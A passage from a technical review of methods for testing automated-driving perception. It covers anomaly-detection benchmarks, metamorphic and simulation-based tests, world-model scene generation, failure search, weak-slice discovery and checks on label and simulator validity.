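| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Test sets of 100 and 382 images | Web photographs in one, staged on roads in the other | Pixels |
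| CODA | 1,500 images in its first version | Existing driving datasets | Boxes |
| STU | 8,022 test scans | Nearly all staged on roads | Lidar points |

CODA includes traffic cones and barriers, which may also occur in a detector's training data, so it is better suited to testing rare objects than unknown ones. For STU, Nekrasov and colleagues checked which objects appeared in the training datasets and chose others, including a computer monitor and a surfboard. They recorded 70 sequences with such objects, 68 of them staged, and kept the labels of 51 sequences private.

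### Anomaly scores and their price in false alarms

An anomaly detector gives every pixel or lidar point a score for how unfamiliar it looks. Benchmarks summarise these scores with AP, as for ordinary detectors, and with FPR95, which fixes the threshold at which the detector flags 95% of the anomalous points:

FPR95 = (ordinary points flagged at that threshold) / (all ordinary points)

Nekrasov and colleagues adapted five methods from image benchmarks to STU. The best method, which used disagreement within an ensemble of three models as a sign of unfamiliarity, had an AP of 0.05 and an FPR95 of 58%. A typical scan has about 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to an anomaly. If an anomaly has 50 points, detecting 48 of them would also flag about 58,000 ordinary points. Even an FPR95 of 1% would produce about 1,000 false positives per scan.

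The same ensemble had an AUROC of 0.87, which is the probability that it rates a random anomalous point as more unfamiliar than a random ordinary one. AUROC is a poor basis for a pass criterion here because it ignores how rare anomalies are.

Scores for whole objects show the problem of false detections more clearly. An object counts as found if the flagged points overlap its labelled points with an IoU of at least 0.5. Max Logit, a simple method based on the network's own outputs, found 26% of the objects, and its published scores imply about 89 false objects for every real one it found. The ensemble found only 17%, but with about 12 false objects for each. Recall alone would therefore rank Max Logit above the ensemble, although it is the worse method.

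Li and colleagues have since reached an AP of 0.61 on the STU test set, about 12 times the ensemble's score. They select a patch of road in a lidar scan, raise some of its points into an irregular bump, and train the detector to flag the bump as an anomaly. A second network component learns what the model's outputs usually look like for each class and adjusts the anomaly score accordingly. This helps with classes such as bicycles, which supply few points and can otherwise look unfamiliar just because they are uncommon.

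That score covers only some of the objects and distances that matter for a car. The staged objects stand on the road, like the artificial bumps, so objects that hang or stretch across it, such as the chains that Waymo's cars hit, need their own tests. STU scores only points within 50 metres, but a car at 100 km/h needs about 105 metres to stop under the earlier assumptions, so the benchmark covers town speeds better than motorway speeds.

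The last limit concerns false alarms. STU does not penalise a detector for flagging parking meters, lamps or utility boxes, which are common on real streets, because they appear unlabelled in the training data. Li and colleagues show their detector flagging an armchair on the road and rubbish bins beside it, and they count both as correct. A car that braked for every bin would be unusable, so the harness has to check whether the planner responds only to anomalies in or near the car's path.

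The recordings of uneventful driving that reveal other false alarms can also show how often the detector reports false obstacles. Suppose a car meets a dangerous unknown object once every 10,000 kilometres, and the detector produces one confirmed false obstacle in the car's path every 100 kilometres. Even if it finds every real object, only one alarm in 101 is genuine. These objects are still worth detecting. Nekrasov and colleagues cite an estimate from the AAA Foundation, an American road-safety charity, that debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014.

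### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

Class-agnostic detection checks only whether something occupies the space the car is about to enter, so the car can stop for an armchair without recognising it. With lidar, a common approach is to remove the ground points and group the remaining ones into objects.

Deciding what counts as ground is difficult. Software that assumes a flat road and treats everything more than 15 centimetres above it as an obstacle will miss a plank 10 centimetres thick. If the road rises by 2%, the surface 30 metres ahead is 60 centimetres higher than under the car, so the software reports the road as an obstacle. Fitting the ground separately in each small area solves the slope problem, but the software can then mistake a wide, low object such as a mattress for ground. Nekrasov and colleagues report that ground removal is sensitive to its settings and misses many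 smaller objects.

A learned detector can also have a general class. Ma and colleagues train theirs to give each object three labels, such as "child", "pedestrian" and "object". They discard the general labels during testing because these duplicate the specific ones, but a test harness could score them separately. However, the model learns "object" only from the classes in its training data, so it may overlook something unfamiliar, such as an armchair. A good test is to train the model without any bicycles and then check whether it at least labels them "object".

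The usual encounter limits can serve as the pass criterion, except that a detection counts whatever class the model assigns. In one of Nekrasov and colleagues' scans, the model confidently labelled a chair on the road as a vehicle. That is a failure for an anomaly detector, but the planner would still have an obstacle to avoid. It would have none in an example from Li and colleagues, where a model labelled an armchair as road.

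Engineers should vary the object's height in steps, for example with planks 5, 10 and 20 centimetres high, and test each height on level roads and just beyond the crest of a hill. They should also test on slopes and speed bumps with no object present, to count false detections.

### Choosing a suitable reaction

Knowing that an object is present is not enough to determine how a car should respond, because a plastic bag and a concrete block may occupy the same space. *CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests the car's response directly. It inserts 50 types of object at different positions in 29 driving scenes, leaving the road, the car's recent movement and its route unchanged. Half of the 3,536 samples keep the surrounding traffic, and the other half have the moving vehicles removed.

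The model under test receives a front-camera image, the car's recent movement and a navigation command. It must choose one action for speed, such as slowing down or stopping, and one for steering, such as keeping the lane or moving slightly left. Several pairs can be acceptable. Three reviewers independently labelled the images that contained traffic. They agreed on the exact set of acceptable pairs for 78.5% of these images and settled the rest by discussion.

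| Model | Ordinary driving | Rare objects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, a small general vision-language model | 12.4% | 50.3% |
| The same model after ordinary fine-tuning on driving data | 58.3% | 32.4% |
| The same model with Tang and colleagues' method | 52.8% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.5, a large general model | 40.0% | 83.0% |

Fine-tuning made the small model much better at ordinary driving and much worse with rare objects. A team that tested only on ordinary driving would have released the fine-tuned version as a large improvement. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to overspecialisation in frequent driving patterns. Removing the other vehicles lowered the fine-tuned model's score from 34.6% to 30.2%, while the original model's score rose slightly. This fits their explanation, since the fine-tuned model may have been relying on the traffic instead of the object.

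Their own method blends the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, freezes the blended weights and trains small added modules. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy fell in some categories. In scenes with traffic, accuracy for people and animals rose from 36.2% to 82.5%, but accuracy for other solid obstacles fell from 30.0% to 22.2%, and for harmless objects from 91.0% to 83.7%. The model also chose to slow down in 84.7% of all samples. A test harness should therefore include a dummy system that always slows down and keeps its lane. That policy would score only 24.7% on ordinary driving, but it could score far higher on a test made up mostly of obstacles.

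Prompt wording affected accuracy more than any part of the method did. Replacing the structured question with a plain one lowered accuracy by 16 points. In a car that uses such a model, the prompt is part of the software version, so the model should be retested whenever the prompt changes.

The inserted objects do not seem to have distorted the ranking much. On 75 real photographs of unusual situations, the new method scored 61.3%, the original model 49.3% and the fine-tuned one 30.7%. The gap between the first two is only nine photographs. Each sample also shows only a single moment, and Tang and colleagues warn against treating the score as a measure of safe driving. Engineers can reuse the design in a closed-loop simulator by having the car drive the same stretch of road three times, once with no object, once with a bag and once with a fallen tree. If the car slows equally in all three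 runs, it has not reacted to the object.

### Have large vision-language models reduced the problem?

Training on broad data has clearly helped models name rare objects. The best evidence is an experiment by Yang and colleagues, whose image detector had learned from more than 10 billion pairs of images and text. When they replaced it with one trained on driving images, the score on rare classes fell from 0.276 to 0.122, while the score on common classes stayed at about 0.80. The rest of the system kept the same design, so the broader training probably explains the original detector's higher score on rare classes. GPT-5.5's score of 83% on rare objects, without any fine-tuning for the task, also suggests that broad training helps.

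In *UniUGP*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models about small objects in anomaly and accident datasets. GPT-4o answered 64.2% correctly, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 75.8%, and their own driving model 89.3%. This is weaker evidence because the questions were mainly multiple choice or true/false, so a model could get many right by guessing, and asking about an object prompts the model to look for it. They had also trained their own model on data from the same collections. The two general models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

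Even with this help, the best rare-class score on nuScenes is 0.29, compared with 0.81 for common classes. Bigger models are not consistently better. In tests by Tang and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 65.5% and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 59.0%. Alpamayo-1.5, a model specialised for driving, chose an acceptable action for 99.7% of people and animals but only 13.8% of other solid obstacles. GPT-5.5 chose an acceptable action for 64.8% of those obstacles.

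Speed is another obstacle. Yang and colleagues' system does not run in real time, and they suggest using it offline, for example to label data. The fastest version of Ma and colleagues' best system takes 360 milliseconds per frame on workstation graphics cards, and a car at 50 km/h travels 5 metres in that time. Class names can also cause problems, because a model trained on internet text may not distinguish trucks from trailers the way a driving dataset does.

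Large models are therefore most useful at present for proposing labels and checking recordings after a drive. The car usually needs a smaller model, and Tang and colleagues showed that such a model can easily lose its ability to recognize rare objects during fine-tuning. Engineers should rerun the rare-object tests after every round of fine-tuning, even if the new training data contain no rare objects.

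## Generating tests that recorded driving does not contain

Some rare objects are almost absent even from huge collections of recordings. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *M4World* fewer than five clips of trucks hauling large trees in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. To test for such cases, engineers can edit a recording, simulate the scene and the sensors, rebuild or generate scenes with neural networks, or let an algorithm search for failures. Each method usually takes more resources than the one before it, and search takes the most because it runs one of the other methods hundreds or thousands of times.

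### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing needs no labels. Engineers change an input in a way that should leave the right answer the same, or alter it in a known way, and then compare the system's outputs before and after. The rule that connects the two outputs is called a metamorphic relation. For example, mirroring an image should mirror the boxes around pedestrians. (The relation doesn't hold for most traffic signs, because mirroring makes their text unreadable.)

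DeepTest (Tian, 2017), an early tool for generating such tests, altered images from a car's camera and checked that the predicted steering stayed about the same. One of the accidents that motivated the work was a 2014 crash in the rain, in which a Hyundai test car's sensors failed to detect signs, lane markings and pedestrians. *LiRTest* applies a similar idea to lidar by moving objects' points and adding weather effects.

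Zhou and Sun tested the lidar detection in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They scattered random points outside the region that the car monitors for obstacles. If *O* is the set of obstacles reported inside the region before the change and *O′* the set afterwards, the relation is

*O* ⊆ *O′*

If the system detects an obstacle in a scan, it should still detect that obstacle after points are added elsewhere in the scan. Tests of this expectation revealed previously unknown bugs in Apollo's object detection.

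Object insertion works similarly. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and a parked car at 45 metres. Engineers use image-editing software to add a van at the opposite kerb, where it hides nothing. The detector should still report the pedestrian and the car, with the same positions and classes, and should also report the van. The results below are invented.

| Image | Pedestrian | Parked car | Van |
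|---|---|---|---|
| Original | reported | reported | not in the image |
| Van added | missing | reported | reported |
| Same area repainted without a van | missing | reported | not in the image |

The second row violates the relation, but the third suggests that this is a false alarm. The pedestrian also disappears from the output when the software repaints the area without adding a van, so the van is not the cause. A close look at the image shows that the software smoothed away her legs. Engineers can catch many such cases automatically by rejecting any edit that changes pixels outside the new object and its shadow. If the test also uses lidar, they have to delete the points that the van would block, or the lidar data will conflict with the camera image in a way that never happens on the road.

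*AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole process. Language models turned 110 traffic rules from Germany and California into relations, such as "if a red light appears at an intersection, the car should slow down". A vision-language model described each recording, and another step picked a relation that suited the recording. Software then edited the image and turned it into a short clip. Six models that predict speed and steering broke the relations in 9% to 28% of the tests, compared with 5% to 16% for nine relations that experts had written.

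Only 41% of the German tests and 48% of the Californian ones were valid, mainly because the requested change often failed to appear in the image. Even valid edits had side effects. When Liang and colleagues asked the software to add a group of pedestrians, it also removed some trees.

Fifteen licensed drivers reviewed 118 of the valid tests. The model broke the relation in 44.1% of these tests. The drivers agreed that it had behaved unsafely in 29.3% of the tests but considered its behaviour reasonable in the other 14.8%, so about a third of the alarms were false. In a further 19% of the tests, the model obeyed the relation but the drivers still saw a problem. These shares are rough because the drivers often disagreed with one another.

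Some false alarms are caused by the relation rather than the edit. One relation required the car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appeared, even if the car was already driving at 40 km/h. Metamorphic tests also fail to catch errors that affect both outputs in the same way. If the detector misses a pedestrian in both the original and edited images, the outputs agree and the test passes.

Relations can cover speed as well as accuracy. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) made fewer than 670 changes to each lidar scan to produce extra detections, which take longer to process. This raised the average detection time by up to 11.5 milliseconds and the share of dropped frames by 9%. At 10 frames a second, the software has to drop any frame that takes more than 100 milliseconds, so a slow detection can have the same effect as a missed one.

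### Simulation with modelled sensors

In a sensor simulator, engineers build a three-dimensional scene, give each surface a material, place the road users and set the weather. The simulator then calculates what each sensor would record. For a lidar, it traces each laser beam to the first surface it hits, calculates the distance and the strength of the echo, and discards echoes too weak to register. For a camera, it calculates the light that reaches each pixel and adds lens distortion, exposure and noise. The simulator also supplies exact labels, even for objects that no sensor can detect, such as a child hidden behind a van.

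Simulation suits obstacles whose shape matters most, such as a chain across a car park, because engineers can vary the chain's height and thickness one at a time. But random simulated traffic is not enough to produce rare scenes. Pham and colleagues ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, in random scenarios in a simulator called AWSIM. Autoware detected more than 20 obstacles in fewer than 0.2% of 36,000 lidar frames. Crowded scenes were about as rare in the real recordings they used, so testers who need a crowded scene have to create it deliberately.

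Simulations typically go wrong when the sensor model leaves out an effect that matters for the test. For example, a lidar whose rows of beams are 0.2° apart has rows 10.5 centimetres apart at 30 metres. If the simulator treats each beam as an infinitely thin line, a row hits a level chain 1 centimetre thick at that distance only about 10% of the time (1 / 10.5) and returns a full echo. A real beam spreads out. With a spread of 0.1°, it is about 5 centimetres wide at 30 metres, so a row touches the chain about 60% of the time, but the chain reflects at most a quarter of the beam's light and the rest continues to whatever is behind it. The simple model therefore produces strong, infrequent echoes where a real lidar would get weak, frequent ones, so it is little use for testing whether the stack detects chains.

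Artificial-looking images cause a similar problem. Running the detector on simulated scenes with ordinary objects is a useful control. If it misses 2% of adults in recordings but 15% of similar adults in the simulator, then a simulated miss of a wheelchair user is weak evidence that it detects wheelchair users poorly. Separate checks are needed to determine whether simulated failures also occur on the road. Building objects and materials by hand also takes a lot of work, so developers have turned to learning scenes from recordings instead.

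### Reconstructed and generated scenes

Neural rendering turns a recorded drive into a scene that a simulator can show from new viewpoints. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in AlpaSim, a simulator from the chip company NVIDIA. The software first puts the camera images, the car's path, the tracks of other road users and the map into one coordinate system. It then uses 3D Gaussian splatting to represent the scene as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs. A separate ground surface and lane map let it detect collisions and driving off the road. At each step, AlpaSim renders the camera images, the driving model outputs a path, and the simulator moves the car before rendering again.

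The reconstruction can only be accurate for surfaces that the original car recorded. If the simulated car moves one lane to the left, the side of a parked van that was out of view may be blurred or missing, and a pedestrian beside it may be distorted. Engineers can check for this by rendering the original path and comparing the detector's output with its output on the real images. They can then move the simulated car sideways in small steps to find where the rendering starts to affect the detector.

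A world model can add things that nobody recorded. It is a neural network that generates video of how a scene develops, given instructions such as the car's path and the positions of other road users. Cheng and colleagues, most of them from the Chinese company Meituan, built one that produces matching video for several cameras together with lidar scans. For each object, the user can supply a box, a class, a reference picture and a description. Among the similar systems they cite, NVIDIA's is intended for real-time closed-loop simulation, XPeng's is intended for evaluating end-to-end driving models, and Xiaomi's combines reconstruction with generation.

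When a world model fails, an object typically does not look as requested or is missing. Cheng and colleagues used a vision-language model to check for this in generated videos and, for comparison, in real ones.

| Check | Generated video | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| An object of the right class is present | 90.6% | 95.4% |
| It matches the reference picture | 62.7% | 87.0% |
| It matches the description | 59.1% | 75.4% |
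| It looks the same from different cameras | 84.5% | 93.3% |

The results for real video show that some of the apparent failures are the checker's mistakes, but a harness that uses the requested positions as labels would still sometimes record a missed pedestrian where the video contains none. The checks covered only objects whose shorter side was at least 100 pixels, so the problem may be worse for distant objects. For the camera in the earlier stop-sign example, a pedestrian half a metre wide is that large only within 5 metres.

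Generation is also slow. On eight NVIDIA A100 graphics processors, the model produces 2.3 frames a second for six cameras and a lidar at reduced resolution. A one-minute test at 10 frames a second takes more than four minutes to generate, and 10,000 such tests would take about a month.

### Training gains and failures found

The best-known results for generated scenes come from using them in training. Cheng and colleagues trained one detector on 50,000 real clips and another on the same clips plus 500 generated clips of tree-hauling trucks. Of 99 labelled boxes around such trucks, the first detector found one (1.0% recall) and the second found 69 (69.7%). Their mAP on ordinary objects was almost the same (66.7% and 66.8%).

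The rise to 69.7% came from training on generated clips. For a tester, the important result is the 1.0% recall before that training, which took 99 labelled boxes to find. Since so few real clips exist, the boxes probably show only a few trucks, possibly the same ones that Cheng and colleagues used to adapt their world model. Recall may therefore be lower for trucks with other loads. To find failures with the world model, engineers would generate clips of trucks with many different loads and run the existing detector on them.

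Liu and colleagues also generated training data by taking video from a single front camera and producing the views that other cameras would have recorded. They used this data to train Alpamayo R1, a model that plans a path from camera images. They then tested the model in AlpaSim on 53 rare events, running each one twice.

| Additional training | AlpaSim score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
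| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| The same drives and generated views of rare events | 0.748 | 0% |
| The same drives and real multi-camera recordings of rare events | 0.764 | 0% |

Training on randomly chosen drives accounts for 85% of the improvement in the average score from 0.534 to 0.748, and the generated views added the remaining 0.032. The generated views also reduced collisions from 11.1% to zero, but this probably represents only two collisions, because the published percentages for the four types of event fit a total of 18 cases. Adding generated views from a second data source left the average score at 0.748. The score for uncommon vehicles rose from 0.717 to 0.765, while the score for complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699.

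The first row of the table is the most useful for a test harness. AlpaSim tested Alpamayo R1 in a closed loop, which replaying recordings cannot provide, and the model collided in more than half of the cases counted. The test did not establish why. The model may have missed an object or chosen a bad path around one it had recognised.

Generated views also need their own labels. In unfamiliar places, the side and rear views that Liu and colleagues generated were plausible but inaccurate, with a typical pixel differing from the real view by more than a fifth of the full brightness range. A test harness that used labels from the original drive could count a parked car as missed even though the generated view never contained it.

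### Searching for likely failures

A search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. Engineers have to specify what counts as a failure, how probable each change to the input is, and which algorithm selects the changes. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied a method called adaptive stress testing to lidar perception in rain. They counted a failure if the tracker lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or if the predicted path ended more than 15 metres from the true position. If *a_t* is the disturbance at time *t* and *p*(*a_t*) its probability, the search has to

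maximise Σ_*t* log *p*(*a_t*), provided that the sequence causes a failure.

After each step, the algorithm receives log *p*(*a_t*) as a reward, which is lower for less probable disturbances. It receives a large penalty if the scene ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the goal is to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail.

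Delecki and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of disturbances and records the total reward for each. It spends more of its later attempts on sequences whose first steps have led to high rewards, while still trying some new ones. A physics-based rain model removed some lidar points, shifted others and added false ones. The researchers ran the search on 123 nuScenes scenes recorded in clear weather, with up to 2,000 attempts per scene.

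| Simulated rain | Scenes with a failure, random search | Scenes with a failure, adaptive stress testing |
|---|---|---|
| 20–40 mm an hour | 25.1% | 51.2% |
| 5–15 mm an hour | 22.1% | 31.7% |

All these failures were tracking errors. In a separate search for prediction errors, light rain made a vehicle in the next lane appear to turn into the car's path, which could cause needless braking. Searching a scene took 90 minutes on average on a desktop computer, so searching all 123 would take nearly eight days. Random search took 60 minutes per scene.

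### Why the worst failure may not matter

A search that only maximises damage tends to find extreme inputs. Delecki and colleagues compared their method, adaptive stress testing, with an adversarial attack that removes the lidar points a detector relies on most. In one scene, the attack removed 112 points from a turning vehicle, and the detector never found it. Adaptive stress testing removed only 15 points, all in one frame. The detector then estimated the vehicle's heading backwards, and the system predicted that it would drive in the opposite direction.

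In this experiment, each of the vehicle's *m* points had the same probability θ = 0.1 of disappearing, independently of the others. The probability of losing one particular set of *n* points is

*p* = θ^*n* × (1 − θ)^(*m* − *n*)

Each additional lost point makes the set (1 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 9 times less probable, so the set of 112 points is 9^97 (more than 10^92) times less probable than the set of 15. An engineer who worked only on the more dramatic 112-point failure could spend weeks on a case that will almost certainly never happen.

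Combining probability with severity gives a better order of priority. Suppose one failure would kill someone but occurs once in 10 billion encounters, and another would injure someone and occurs once in 100,000. With the earlier severity weights of 100 and 10, the expected harm per encounter is 0.00000001 for the first failure and 0.0001 for the second. The second is 10,000 times as high, so the milder failure takes priority.

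These probabilities are accurate only if the disturbance model is. Spray from a lorry can hide all the points on one side of a car at once, but a model that removes points independently gives this almost no probability. The probability of one sequence is also not the failure rate, because many other sequences may cause the same failure. Testers can use likelihood weighting to decide which failures to examine first, but they need a different kind of sampling to estimate how often those failures occur.

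Searches can also find failures caused by faults in the simulator. If pedestrians turn transparent at a certain sun angle, a search for missed pedestrians will probably find that angle quickly. Repeating each failure with a different simulator or image editor can expose such faults. Metamorphic relations can help too. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes how Han and Zhou used them to separate genuine faults from false positives in automatically generated edge cases. For example, a car may be unable to avoid a pedestrian who steps out 5 metres ahead, but it should not hit her if she steps out 50 metres ahead.

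### Finding weak slices

Engineers usually learn more from a weak slice, a set of similar inputs on which the detector often fails, than from a single failure, which may be a fluke. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) generated such sets in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*. Their software cuts a car out of a photograph, changes its colour, rotates it, sets its size and position, and paints a new background. For each combination of these attributes, it makes 16 images that differ only in random details and calculates the detector's error rate.

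One detector, FCOS, labelled a purple coupe on a foggy street as a suitcase in all 16 images. When the researchers turned the car by another 10°, FCOS recognised it in all 16. In another set of images, with a plain blue background, a small version of YOLO mistook every sedan for an aeroplane. Three of the four other detectors made no errors on that set, which is good evidence that the images showed cars.

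Some slices are less convincing. The three main detectors in the study had average error rates of 17% to 30% on clearly visible cars, so the artificial images probably caused some of the errors. When many slices are tested, some will also look suspicious by chance. If a detector fails on 10% of images in every slice, about 17 in 1,000 slices will have at least five errors in 16 images. Engineers should generate new images for each suspicious slice before they act on it. Sixteen errors in 16 images are far too many for chance, although the image software could still be their common cause.

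A follow-up, *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024), tested 1,200 scene layouts. A YOLO model had the best standard scores but did worse than two other detectors on the weak slices the paper found in two-car scenes.

Slice discovery also works on existing recordings, with far fewer resources. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose weaknesses such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model then rated from 0 to 1 how well each object fitted the description. The method keeps a proposal only if errors become more common as the fit improves. For example, if the detector misses 10% of bicycles rated around 0.55 and 45% of those rated around 0.95, the slope of the miss rate against the rating is (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.88, above the required 0.2. The check rejected "very distant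 cars" because errors did not rise consistently with the rating.

On average, 73% of the ten best-fitting objects for each weakness that experts had identified in advance belonged to it, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. The method returned 102 slices instead of 3,666. However, Zhang and colleagues had replaced all the detector's outputs outside the known weak slices with correct ones, which makes the task easier than it would be on real test results. The method also can't find a weakness with objects that hardly appear in the recordings, so engineers would still need generated images to test for a tree-hauling truck.

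### Choosing a method

The table suggests where to start for each failure class, and what to check before treating a result as a real failure.

| Failure class | Method to try first | What to vary | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed rare obstacles | Sensor simulation for thin or low objects; a world model for objects with a complex appearance | Thickness, height, load, background | The beam model is realistic, and the object is visible in the output |
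| Familiar objects that look unusual | Slice discovery in recordings, then generated images | Clothing, colour, angle | People or other detectors recognise the object |
| Unstable labels and lost memory | Search over sequences of disturbances | Timing and length of gaps in detection | The sequence is reasonably probable |
| Degraded sensing that goes unnoticed | Metamorphic tests, then sensor simulation | Density of fog or dust, angle of glare | All sensors receive the same conditions |
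| Misread scenes and surfaces | A world model | Depth of water, source and density of smoke | The image shows the intended depth or density |
| False alarms | Metamorphic tests, then closed-loop reconstruction | Litter, shadows, steam, parked vehicles | The added object really is harmless |
| Worse detection of some groups of people | Metamorphic tests that replace only the person | Age, skin colour, wheelchair or other aid | The edits are equally realistic for every group |

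## Checking that the library is valid

A failed test is evidence about the detector only if the test is sound. An image generator may have left out the pedestrian's legs, or a labeller may have drawn her box in the wrong place. A pass can also mislead if the library contains few of the encounters the car will have on the road. Engineers can check a library with five questions.

| Question | Procedure | Sign of failure |
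|---|---|---|
| Are the reference labels right? | Relabel a sample, compare with other sensors, search for missing labels | Label errors are about as common as the misses that the pass criterion allows |
| Do synthetic scenes produce the same errors as real ones? | Run the detector on matched real and synthetic scenes | The detector misses different objects in each |
| Does the library match the ODD? | Compare its contents with exposure data | A common road condition has few or no entries |
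| How much is still unseen? | Count the event types that occur only once in a road log | New types keep appearing at the same rate |
| Does the library detect bad models? | Test damaged models, then follow releases on the road | Damaged models pass |

### Are the reference labels right?

Missing labels are the most harmful kind of label error because they can hide the worst failures. Suppose labellers overlook 5% of pedestrians, mainly half-hidden ones, and the detector misses 1% of the labelled pedestrians and 40% of the unlabelled ones. The harness reports a miss rate of 1%, but the true rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%.

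To estimate how many labels are missing, two people can label the same random sample without seeing each other's work. If one finds 190 pedestrians, the other finds 180, and 171 pedestrians are in both sets, the estimated total is 190 × 180 / 171 = 200. The first labeller therefore missed about 5%. This assumes that the labellers miss pedestrians independently. In practice both tend to overlook the same half-hidden pedestrians, so the true total is probably higher.

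A separate set of sensors can find objects that are invisible in the car's own data. Hoss and colleagues describe a reference perception system that observes the scene at the same time as the system under test. The two systems' clocks must match closely, because an error of 0.05 seconds shifts the measured position of a car travelling at 50 km/h by 0.7 metres.

People can't relabel everything, so software has to suggest where to look. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) ran a lidar detector over labelled recordings and kept the tracks that matched no human label. Their software ranked these tracks by how typical their size and speed were for the class. A steady track with the volume and speed of a truck is probably a truck that the labellers missed, while a track whose volume changes wildly is more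 likely the detector's mistake.

Kang and colleagues found label errors in 32 of the 46 validation scenes of a public dataset from Lyft, although a commercial vendor had labelled it. They also checked one 15-second scene from an internal dataset exhaustively and found 24 unlabelled objects. Their software had ranked 18 of these among its top ten candidates for each class. In the Lyft scenes with errors, 69% of the software's top ten candidates were real label errors, compared with 32% to 39% for a hand-written consistency check. One unlabelled object in the internal dataset was a motorcycle close to the car, visible for less than a second, which the company's auditors had also missed.

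The 75% recall comes from a single scene, and the search covered only cars, trucks, pedestrians and motorcycles. The search also cannot find an object that both the labellers and the detector missed. The same problem arises when a model drafts the labels, as *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes for large annotation projects. A library for rare objects therefore still needs a random sample that people label from scratch.

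### Do synthetic scenes produce the same errors as real ones?

The most direct check is a paired test, in which engineers run the same detector on a recording and its reconstruction and compare the results object by object. The invented results below cover 1,000 pedestrians in two reconstructions of the same recordings.

| | Missed in both | Missed only in the recording | Missed only in the reconstruction | Missed in neither |
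|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction A | 45 | 5 | 5 | 945 |
| Reconstruction B | 3 | 47 | 47 | 903 |

The detector misses 5% of pedestrians in both the recording and each reconstruction, so the average scores are identical. But reconstruction A reproduces 45 of the 50 real misses, while B reproduces only three, about what chance would produce. Overall agreement with the recording is also misleadingly high for B, at 91%, because the detector finds most pedestrians in any version. The share of real misses that each reconstruction reproduces is more informative, at 90% for A and 6% for B.

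Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call for tables like this in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, their review of 235 studies. They distinguish false confidence, when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, from false alarms, when it fails in simulation but passes in reality. False confidence matters more for safety, while false alarms waste engineers' time. For B, both numbers are 47.

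In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) ran paired tests on nuScenes with a neural rendering method. To measure detection agreement, they treated the detections on real images as correct and scored those on rendered images against them. They then swapped the roles and averaged the two scores, so identical detections would give 100%.

| Model | mAP, real images | mAP, rendered images | Agreement |
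|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2% | 13.5% | 46.3% |
| PETR | 38.6% | 20.2% | 55.4% |
| BEVFormer | 38.4% | 29.1% | 76.6% |
| MapTRv2, fine-tuned (maps road edges and lane lines) | 25.2% | 24.3% | 73.9% |

PETR and BEVFormer have almost the same score on real images, but PETR's score drops much more on rendered ones. A simulator that is adequate for one detector may therefore be inadequate for another, and engineers should repeat the paired test whenever the detector changes substantially. Comparing average scores is not enough. MapTRv2's scores on real and rendered images differ by less than one percentage point, but its outputs differ considerably.

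These were favourable conditions, with daytime scenes, no heavy rain, and viewpoints between recorded ones. When Lindström and colleagues moved the virtual camera 2 metres sideways, the agreement of a fine-tuned BEVFormer fell from 77.4% to 59.5%. Some of that drop may be legitimate, because a real camera in the new position would also have a different view, but there is no real image from that position to check how much.

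Fine-tuning on rendered images raised PETR's agreement from 55.4% to 70.7% but lowered its mAP on real images from 38.6% to 35.1%. Fine-tuning also changes the system under test, so results from the fine-tuned model do not apply directly to a car that will run the original.

Low agreement does not reveal its cause. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) separates disagreement caused by slightly wrong object positions from disagreement caused by wrong object appearance. Simple counts can expose some problems before any detector runs. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) compared simulated copies of two roadside lidar sites with data from the real sites. The copies had no walking pedestrians. Their frames had about 220,000 points, compared with 50,000 in the cropped real frames, and their boxes fitted objects more tightly than the real labels did. A detector score alone would have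 combined the effects of all these differences.

A detector may give the same output for a real image and its synthetic counterpart while relying on different parts of them. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) searched for a small change to each image that would shift a model's output by a set amount. The changed pixels form a map of what the output depends on. The researchers compared these maps for 96 pairs of real and synthetic scenes, using ten image generators and three models, which gave 2,880 cases. In 426 of them (15%), the images and outputs matched well but the maps differed strongly. In a control experiment with a planted fault, only the maps revealed the fault.

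The researchers defined "good" and "strongly" relative to the other cases, so the 15% is not a rate of dangerous cases. For two of the three models, two ways of calculating the maps ranked the generators inconsistently. The method is better for choosing pairs to inspect than for setting a pass limit.

A simulator can be harder or easier than the real world, and nobody can assume in advance which it will be. Lindström's rendered images made detectors perform worse, which mostly causes false alarms. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, the simulator was too easy. Of 67 paired runs with different outcomes, 57 succeeded in simulation and failed on the real robot. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that, according to engineers at several driving companies, a simulator suitable for testing planning may still be unsuitable for testing perception.

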